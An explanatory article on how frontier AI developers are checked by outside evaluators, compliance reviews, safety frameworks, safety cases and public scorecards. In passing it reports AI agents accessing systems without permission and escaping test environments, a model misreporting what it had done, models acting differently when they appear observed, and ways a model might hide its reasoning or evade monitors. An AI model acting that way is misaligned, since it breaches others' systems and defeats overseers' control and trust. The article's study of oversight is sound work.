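# Accountability and Independent Evaluation of AI Developers

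## Who checks an AI developer, and what checking means

Independent evaluation of AI developers means that people outside a company check its claims about the safety of its AI models and about its own conduct. It mostly concerns companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of capability benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore lose frontier status because its rivals improve.

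AI developers report on themselves in system cards and safety frameworks. A developer usually publishes a system card with a major new model, describing the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given threshold. Twelve companies had a safety framework by May 2025, according to Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*.

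### From developer to user

A model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts step by step. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular moments, and tests some of them. It may also use a model inside the company long before releasing it to the public.

After release, organisations called deployers use the model in their own work or products. A hospital that builds an appointment assistant on a model it pays for is a deployer. It typically doesn't hold the model's weights. It sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, and it adds its own instructions, documents and limits. The last party is the user, in this case a patient typing a question.

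The roles of developer and deployer overlap. Brundage and colleagues also count as a developer any company that significantly extends what an existing frontier model can do, through further training or by connecting it to new tools. Most developers also deploy their own models in-house.

Each party knows things that the others don't. The developer knows what went into training, which checkpoints misbehaved and which worrying test results never reached the system card. The hospital knows what its staff and patients ask, and how often the assistant gets the clinic's opening hours wrong. The patient knows what happened after following the advice, but may not know which company's model gave it. For safety claims, the most important gap is between the people who run the safety process and everyone else. According to Homewood and colleagues, "everyone else" includes customers, governments and rival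 companies, and even the developer's own board, senior management and employees who work on other things.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave two reasons for not publishing everything: some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. These reasons are convenient for a developer, but they have some merit. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more scrutiny, accept that many details should stay confidential and add that most readers could not interpret them anyway. They propose letting a qualified outsider see the private material and publish a conclusion.

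A long chain also makes blame hard to place. If the hospital's assistant gives a patient dangerous advice, the fault might lie in the model's training, the hospital's instructions or an old leaflet that somebody uploaded. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) calls this the problem of "many hands", a term from a 1996 paper by co-author Helen Nissenbaum for cases where several actors contribute to a harm and it is hard to say who is responsible. Brundage and colleagues would start with the model at the top of the chain, because making it safer improves every product built on it, and because nobody can fully trust an audit of the hospital's system until someone has audited the model.

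### Who does the checking

Deployers have to decide whether to rely on a model, and they can decline to buy it. Before signing a contract, they can try the model on their own tasks, read the system card and question the developer, but few can do much more. Brundage and colleagues see helping such deployers as one of the main uses of outside audits, because a hospital or government agency without AI specialists could rely on a shared assessment instead of attempting its own.

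Independent evaluators are outside organisations that test AI models and scrutinise the companies that make them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies what AI systems can do autonomously, assesses risks at developers and investigates incidents. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, its staff described its early work with developers as informal pilots and argued for formal arrangements with commitments on access. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, none of which a deployer would ordinarily get. Since October 2026, METR has been an embedded evaluator at Anthropic, working inside the company. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office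 space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

Apollo Research focuses on whether models covertly work against the people who are supposed to control them. In November 2026 it announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has a narrower task there. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how much deception and manipulation OpenAI's own tests catch in its models.

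In August 2026, researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the person seemed to work at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* for Scientific American. They still matter to anyone who tests a model to learn how it treats ordinary users.

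Outside organisations that work inside a developer don't all do the same job. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names a fourth organisation, Goodfire, whose researchers analyse what happens inside a model as it trains. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. It may be very useful, but it is less useful to a deployer or regulator who wants to know whether OpenAI's claims are true.

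Public bodies use different tools to check AI developers. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models. Brundage and colleagues report that, before some releases, the two bodies' testers found safety problems that the developers then addressed. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, do not need their own AI laboratories because they can take companies to court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes his allegation that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" at the company.

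### Four checks on one claim

People and companies use "evaluated", "verified", "reviewed" and "audited" almost interchangeably, but the words describe different work. To see the differences, suppose a developer states that its model refuses dangerous biology requests.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it. To test whether a model refuses harmful requests, for example, an evaluator might write 1,000 of them, some blunt, some disguised as homework, and some spread over several messages so that no single message looks alarming. If the model refuses 970, its refusal rate on those requests is 97 per cent. The result does not show whether that rate is good or whether the requests resemble what a determined person would try.

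Verification means confirming whether a particular claim is true, and the developer's claim is too vague to verify as it stands. It leaves unclear whether "refuses" means always or usually, whether the model itself declines or a separate filter blocks the answer, and whether the developer tested the version that it went on to sell. A verifier would have to restate it as a claim that could be proved false, for instance that the released version, with its filters on, refused 97 per cent of a given set of 1,000 requests. The verifier could then inspect the logs and repeat the test. Even if the figure is correct, the original claim might still mislead if the 30 requests that got through were the most dangerous.

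In a compliance review, an outside party assesses whether a company is following its own safety framework. For example, a framework might require a refusal test by a separate team and approval by a named executive before any model with advanced biological knowledge goes on sale. The reviewer would use dates, records and interviews to establish whether the test came before the release, who approved the release, and whether anyone objected. The reviewer might complete the review without querying the model. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an adequacy review, which asks whether the framework would be good enough even if everyone followed it.

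An audit can include all of this work. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. Auditors also give their conclusion an assurance level, a degree of confidence that depends on how much they saw. They would probably examine matters that the sentence about refusals leaves out, such as whether employees can switch the filter off, whether the version staff use internally has a filter at all, and how well the company guards the weights against theft. Brundage and colleagues insist on this wider view because a model can cause harm even if no customer has ever used it.

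These checks can give opposite results for the same model. If the model refuses nearly all harmful requests but the company skipped a test it had promised, the claim holds and the compliance review fails. The staff may also pass the review by following every step in the framework, yet sell a model that explains how to culture a pathogen.

Specialists don't fully agree on what to call these checks. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" for checks against a company's voluntary commitments, because "compliance audit" usually refers to legal duties and "audit" suggests a more formal process with higher assurance. Brundage and colleagues use "auditing" for rigorous private work whether or not a law requires it. Krywko wrote in September 2026 that there was no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. Customers therefore learn little from a developer's announcement of an audit unless the developer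 also says what the auditors examined and which question they answered.

### When checking amounts to accountability

Accountability requires more than a check, because a check can be thorough and correct and still change nothing. The usual starting point is a definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which the political scientist Bovens wrote in 2007 about the institutions of the European Union. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies the same scheme to AI systems, with a forum that can request information, discuss it and impose a sanction.

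By this definition, a system card does not make a developer accountable. Anyone can read it, but publishing it does not oblige the developer to answer follow-up questions. Bovens makes a similar point about open government, which he considers necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because it need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum. The hospital in contract talks comes closer to holding the developer accountable. If the hospital can ask how the developer measured refusals, find the answer unconvincing and buy from someone else, the developer is modestly accountable to it, at least until the hospital signs the contract.

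It is harder to say whether Anthropic is accountable to METR. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question those publicly without revealing what Anthropic withheld. These rights let METR examine Anthropic and publish its findings, but not stop a model release.

METR's assessment of Anthropic meets most of Bovens's conditions for accountability. Anthropic took on the obligation voluntarily, which Bovens allows, since he counts voluntary audits as self-imposed obligations. METR can ask questions, and a published assessment is a judgement. But for Bovens, the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from merely providing information, and METR can neither fine Anthropic nor block the release of a model.

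Ombudsmen and many government audit offices can expose waste and recommend improvements, but they usually cannot enforce their recommendations. Parliament does that by pressing the minister, who presses the agency. Consequences may therefore come from someone other than the reviewing body, and they may be informal, as when bad publicity wrecked the career of the European commissioner Edith Cresson. METR, which evaluates AI models, can likewise be part of a working system of accountability if others with power act on its findings. For example, a deployer might cancel a deployment, a board might delay a launch, or an attorney general might sue. If nobody with power acts on a damning report about Anthropic, or could be expected to, the public has learned something but Anthropic has not been held accountable.

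Those who could act may not want the same thing, which Bovens calls the problem of "many eyes". For example, a drug company may complain that the model refuses too many biology questions, while a security official complains that it refuses too few.

Evaluators also differ from a national audit office in that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, while a ministry does not pick its own auditor. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told reporters for Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that she hears evaluators say "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Where that is true, evaluators risk losing access because of what they report.

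Until 2026 this was largely a subject for specialists. Then AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, accessed real computer systems without permission during tests by several laboratories. Agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and admissions of similar incidents followed, including one that involved an Australian government website. Checks on the finished product would not have helped much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, the version that outside testers had usually received. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators into their companies, with access like that of employees. METR's staff began work at Anthropic in October,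 and OpenAI named its four organisations in November. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several researchers said OpenAI's terms fell well short of the promise.

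## What a developer can be held to

Outsiders can hold a developer to its own statements or to a standard of conduct. Brundage and colleagues name three such standards: the company's own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. No single document sets out industry best practice. People who appeal to it usually mean some mixture of the companies' safety frameworks, a set of commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul, a European code of practice, two general standards for managing AI, and the reports of an industry body.

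### What counts as good practice

Homewood and colleagues describe safety frameworks as a best practice for managing frontier risks, although each company writes its own. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, lists capabilities that call for stronger precautions. One is the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. For each capability, Anthropic sets out its own plans and a recommendation for the industry, usually that a developer should make "a strong argument" that some catastrophe is unlikely.

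Anthropic is much more exact about procedure. It promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and to commission an outside review roughly once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. An outsider can check most of that by looking at dates, but dates don't show whether Anthropic has met the standard of "a strong argument". Anthropic also concedes in the policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

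OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sets two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes and needs safeguards during development as well. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A reviewer could establish whether the group met and what the leadership did with its advice. Establishing whether the safeguards were sufficient would be much harder, since OpenAI both writes the criteria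 and applies them.

In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its Preparedness Framework to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anyone who accuses OpenAI of ignoring its framework therefore has to specify which of the two documents they mean.

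An early outside standard for developers was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But the companies choose their own thresholds, so two of them can keep the same commitment and release models with very different levels of risk.

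The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is far more detailed. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025 after consulting developers, academics and civil society groups. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models. A developer that signs the chapter must assess each model for four named dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It must also report on each model to the AI Office. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. Signing is voluntary, but the Code gives signatories a way to show that they comply with binding law. Each company still sets its own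 criteria for how much risk to accept.

The two general standards are less specific. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI, so the hospital with the appointment assistant could follow it too. NIST groups risk management under the headings govern, map, measure and manage, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, requires a company to have a management system that includes an AI policy, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. An outside body can certify that the company has these in place. A company could in principle hold the certificate while selling a dangerous model, because the certificate covers how the company runs itself.

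The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, is closer to the daily work of testing models. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how outsiders can repeat a developer's tests, apply their own methods or lend expertise that the developer lacks. Assessors with limited time usually repeat the tests whose results were surprising or close to a danger threshold. But the Forum says that it is describing its members' practices rather than prescribing standards, "especially as they do not exist at this time".

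The same conduct can be acceptable under one of these standards and not under another. Suppose a developer releases a powerful model without letting any outsider test whether it helps with biological weapons. Most of the standards would allow this. A signatory of the EU Code would need a good excuse, such as being unable to find qualified evaluators. A signatory of the Seoul commitments only has to explain how outsiders take part in its risk assessment, "if at all". Members of the Forum bring in outside assessors "where appropriate". An ISO auditor would check whether the company's own procedures called for an outside test. Anthropic's policy requires it to get an external review of a Risk Report only if the model could dramatically speed up research and the report's public version leaves out important information.

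### Four kinds of claim

Outsiders can often hold a developer more firmly to its own statements, provided they identify what kind of statement each one is. Some safety claims are about the past. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let automated graders score the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, while training some recent models by reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the graders score the results. Monitors read the chain of thought for signs of misconduct, so a model that is rewarded for presentable reasoning may learn to hide its plans. Someone with the grader settings and logs could determine conclusively whether the graders saw the chain of thought in a particular run.

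It is unclear from the records whether the accident did lasting damage. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside researcher weighed the evidence that the models were still as easy to monitor, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Outsiders sometimes cannot check even simple facts about the past. OpenAI has published the scores of successive models on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the figures come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them.

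A developer's description of a current safeguard should be tested as well as recorded. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted in November, says that the company monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. An evaluator could check this by staging harmless misbehaviour and seeing whether the monitoring detects it. The evaluator should also ask which settings are not monitored, and repeat the test whenever the system changes. Even an honest description may be wrong. In September, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. An engineer describing those restrictions the day before would probably have said in good faith that they worked.

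A promise is neither true nor false when a company makes it. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz thought that the November agreements did not meet this pledge, but he hoped that the pilot would lead to it. Without a deadline, nobody can tell whether a company has broken a promise or is only late in keeping it. One of Anthropic's promises does have a deadline. The company will publish a discussion of certain powerful internal models within 30 days of determining that a model is in scope. A reviewer would therefore have to check when Anthropic made that determination and whether it should have done so earlier.

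Judgements are the hardest to check. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before pushing ahead with tasks. How much deception is too much is a judgement, and so was the decision, less than a month earlier, that the predecessor was good enough to release. An evaluator could reproduce every test score for both models and still not know whether OpenAI had set the right threshold. Outsiders had little reason to suspect a judgement that led the company to give up a product, but they have more reason to examine a judgement that the risk is low, because it allows a company to go ahead.

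### How a safety case breaks up a judgement

Some industries deal with this problem by making companies set out their reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases, which have a history in safety-critical industries, as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it does not pose an unacceptable risk. Somebody still has to say what risk is unacceptable, but a safety case requires the developer to show how it got from its evidence to its conclusion.

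On 28 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which its agents escaped their test environments, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become more complex in unforeseen ways with each new level of capability.

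The judgement at issue is that the company can continue the run without unacceptable risk. OpenAI's guidelines break it up into claims that training is not teaching the model to misbehave, that a model which misbehaves anyway cannot get out, and that somebody will notice in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the measures behind each claim:

- **Training.** Staff and AI agents review the training data, and graders penalise models that exploit flaws in a task. The graders cannot see the chain of thought. If a model recognises too often that it is being tested, the company holds it back.
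- **Containment.** Teams use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandboxes (isolated environments in which models work) and every service that a model could reach from them.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misconduct, alerts a person on call, and can pause the run automatically. The company stores transcripts so that neither an agent nor an employee can alter them later.

An outsider can check most of this, using review records and grader settings for the training claim and the results of the attacks for containment. Monitoring is the easiest to test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August that OpenAI had already adopted a rule that a process stops if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. An evaluator could trigger an alert and time the response.

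OpenAI also wants several senior managers to review each safety case, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that each of them should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. These measures would leave a record of names and dates for a compliance review.

The people who approve a run still have to judge whether the safeguards are enough together. Suppose that a misbehaving model has a one in 100 chance of escaping its sandbox, and that the monitors miss one escape in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, a misbehaving model escapes unnoticed once in 1,000 cases. But a model that is clever enough to find a gap in the sandbox may also be good at evading the monitors. If the monitors miss every model that can escape, the chance of an unnoticed escape is one in 100. An evaluator who confirmed both original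 numbers and multiplied them would then underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

Mowshowitz worries about risks that nobody thought to put on OpenAI's list. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which he did not find in the guidelines. He thought OpenAI would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if it did everything on the list, but that the result would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, whether inside the company or to the public.

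By November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review of each model before it moved from research to internal use, and another before release. For its assessment at OpenAI, Apollo Research has split the judgement that the models are not covertly working against the company into four claims, which Mowshowitz lists. The claims are that training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

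These claims depend on one another. If a model can hide its reasoning, a clean record of internal use proves little, because the monitors might have missed attempts at misbehavior. The Frontier Model Forum warns reviewers about arguments that treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence. It also points out that documents describe how a system is meant to work, which may differ from how it works in practice. A reviewer who only reads a safety case can find a bad inference in it but may miss a monitor that doesn't work.

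### When the companies write the standard

There is a serious argument that best practice can't hold AI developers accountable. A practice should count as best only once a field has enough experience to know what works, and AI developers lack that experience. The companies under scrutiny also write much of the standard and can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. If this is true, holding a developer to best practice means holding it to whatever it and its rivals currently do.

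AI safety is a young field. A critic of OpenAI's safety decisions complained in *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* that there was "basically no literature" on what counts as an adequate safeguard, and urged companies to publish their criteria before deciding whether a model meets them. David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned, argues that AI laboratories operate with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear power or aviation. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he also thinks they should rely on the safety experts those industries already have. Nobody knows how much deception in a model is tolerable, but other industries have long known about tamper-proof records, emergency drills and second signatures, so a developer that lacks these can't use unsettled science as an excuse.

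The companies have also influenced the standards they are held to. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. Some of this was unavoidable, because few people outside the companies knew how to test frontier models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, with the working title Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI says that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Such definitions would help every evaluator, even if the companies benefit too. But a body that its members control may adopt only the practices they all already follow. Independent drafters went further in the EU Code, although they still let each company set its own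 acceptable level of risk.

Anthropic's policy shows that companies can rewrite their own safety rules. In 2023, the company committed to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped that commitment in the February 2026 version. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

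Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is far ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation has arisen. Neither promise applies in the most likely case, where several companies are close together and some are careless.

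Anthropic's main reason for no longer binding itself to safety pauses was that the danger to the public depends on all developers. It argued that if a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic accepted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic had also come to regard fixed lists of required controls as too rigid.

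Critics replied that the pledge was meant for exactly this situation. Competition was not a surprise in 2026, and a promise to pause is worth something only if the company keeps it when pausing puts it at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

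Anthropic's argument against unilateral pauses is reasonable, but it does not resolve the complaint about trust. If the reasoning is sound, the company should not have made the pledge, and people who relied on it were relying on a mistake. A compliance review would not catch this, because Anthropic's rules allowed it to change the policy, and a reviewer who compared its conduct with the new text could find everything in order. Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, which contain a version of the old pledge, but they are a weak means of holding the company to it because each signatory defines intolerable risk for itself.

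Companies sometimes hold back without being obliged to. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in the autumn, and says that this put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and, according to InfoCom, said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. Each company chose when to stop and for how long, so outsiders had no earlier promise to measure either pause against.

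A reviewer can hold a developer to the policy that was in force on the day of a decision if old versions remain available. Anthropic keeps earlier versions online and marks the changes in most of the later ones. Its changelog lists four more versions between April and July 2026. A reviewer can therefore ask whether the company changed a rule shortly before it would have applied. Reviewers can also use old versions to see where rules have become narrower. In 2025, for example, OpenAI moved persuasion risk out of its Preparedness Framework and into other policies.

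OpenAI has since proposed rules that no company could rewrite alone. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want shared standards to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They also want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a set capability threshold. They suggest basing the thresholds on perplexity, although OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that its values are hard to compare between laboratories. According to InfoCom, the proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

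## What can be judged from public documents

Most people who want to check a developer have only its publications and the product it sells, but they can still catch some things, especially by comparing documents. One example is the reporting of human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Anthropic ran two for Claude Opus 4.6. Its system card for Opus 4.7 says that its general process for assessing biological risk includes uplift trials, but lists none for that model. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised uplift trial since GPT-5's system card. These details come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Readers who compare the cards can see that the later ones report no such trials, but in OpenAI's case they can't tell whether the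 company stopped running them or stopped reporting them.

Comparing safety frameworks also reveals patterns that might look like quirks in a single framework. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* names six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that say in their frameworks that they consider how much risk their models pose relative to competitors' models. A company that reasons this way could accept a dangerous model because a rival already sells one that is just as dangerous.

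Checking whether a promised document exists takes even less expertise. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, each promised to publish a safety framework when they signed the Seoul commitments. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute found that neither had done so.

Outsiders can also test the product. Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, for example, uses five sets of questions to test models for problems such as social bias and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Among the models in the Institute's table, Alibaba's had the highest average, 0.98 out of 1, just ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Alibaba's overall grade in the same index was a D-, partly because it has no published safety framework.

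Test scores need careful reading too. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on the multiple-choice bias questions, which is worse than random guessing. The scoring accepts only exact matches, so the model probably answered in the wrong format. Google's average of 0.87 covers only the other four tests, so somebody seems to have left the zero out. A deployer who compared only the averages would not know that Google's covered fewer tests.

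### Three scorecards

Three organisations do this kind of reading systematically. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much companies disclose about their models and how they build them, but does not judge whether the models are safe. The Future of Life Institute asks outside experts to grade companies' safety practices from A to F. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates safety frameworks. Its researchers adapted its criteria from other high-risk industries and applied them to 12 frameworks (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025).

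| | Transparency Index | AI Safety Index | SaferAI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | December 2025 | July 2026 | 2025 |
| Measures | 100 indicators | 37 indicators | 65 weighted criteria |
| Who scores | Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton | Seven outside experts | SaferAI's staff |
| Companies scored | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Companies' part | 7 wrote their own reports | 5 answered a survey | Publishing a framework |
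| Average | 41 out of 100 | 1.27, roughly a D+ | 26% |
| Range | 14 (xAI, Midjourney) to 95 (IBM) | 0.33 (Mistral) to 2.66 (Anthropic) | 18% (xAI) to 35% (Anthropic) |
| Change since previous edition | Down 17 points | Meta up, the other seven repeat entrants down | Anthropic and Google DeepMind down |

The averages for the AI Safety Index and SaferAI are simple means of the companies' scores. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

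Much of the 17-point fall in transparency comes from changes in the index itself. (The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), puts the new average at 40, not 41.) The Stanford team scored four companies for the first time, and they averaged 21.5. Without them the average would have been about 50, so they account for roughly half of the fall. The team also made several indicators harder to satisfy and added new ones. Even so, IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, raised their scores, while Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

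Companies also became less willing to take part, which the new indicators can't explain as easily. In 2024, 74 per cent of the companies the team contacted agreed to report on their own transparency, but only 30 per cent did in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the Stanford team searched public sources by hand and then used an AI agent to look for anything it had missed. A company that didn't submit a report could lose points if the team overlooked something it had published in an obscure place.

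Small changes in a company's AI Safety Index score mean little. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), 2.67 in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and 2.66 in July 2026. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in the July table with a score of 2.28, which is 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+, but the text of the same report still lists it as a C+. Some of the index's indicators also have little to do with how safely a company works, such as whether it answered the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

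SaferAI's approach is easier to analyse because it gives each criterion a weight. A July grading sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) uses the same four-part scheme as SaferAI's study and includes the calculations. Its decision-making section has four equally weighted criteria. Anthropic scored 25 per cent for naming a person responsible for each risk, zero for having a management risk committee that meets regularly, and 75 per cent each for its rules on whether to go ahead and its procedures for escalating incidents. Its average of 44 per cent was the highest of the five companies on the sheet. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would have reached 63 per cent using only practices already in place at those companies.

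### From document to grade

One indicator in the AI Safety Index covers whether independent experts get meaningful access to a model before its public release. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Institute's staff filled in the entry using the system card and the company's survey answers.

The entry names the outside testers, including Apollo Research, which tested for deception, and the British and American government institutes, which tested cybersecurity. The longest continuous access any tester had was between two and three weeks. The deepest access was to an unfiltered version that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. According to OpenAI, payment never depends on a tester's findings. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before the release, and OpenAI has the final say on what goes into the system card. The company also disclosed that the outside tests finished only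 after its own staff had used the model widely.

Anthropic's entry, for Opus 4.7, is shorter. It names one tester, the UK AI Security Institute, and doesn't specify whether there were financial ties or when the testing took place. Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no outside tests. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, the company, then called Zhipu AI, had answered yes to the same question, but explained that it *intended* to share its model with organisations it preferred not to name.

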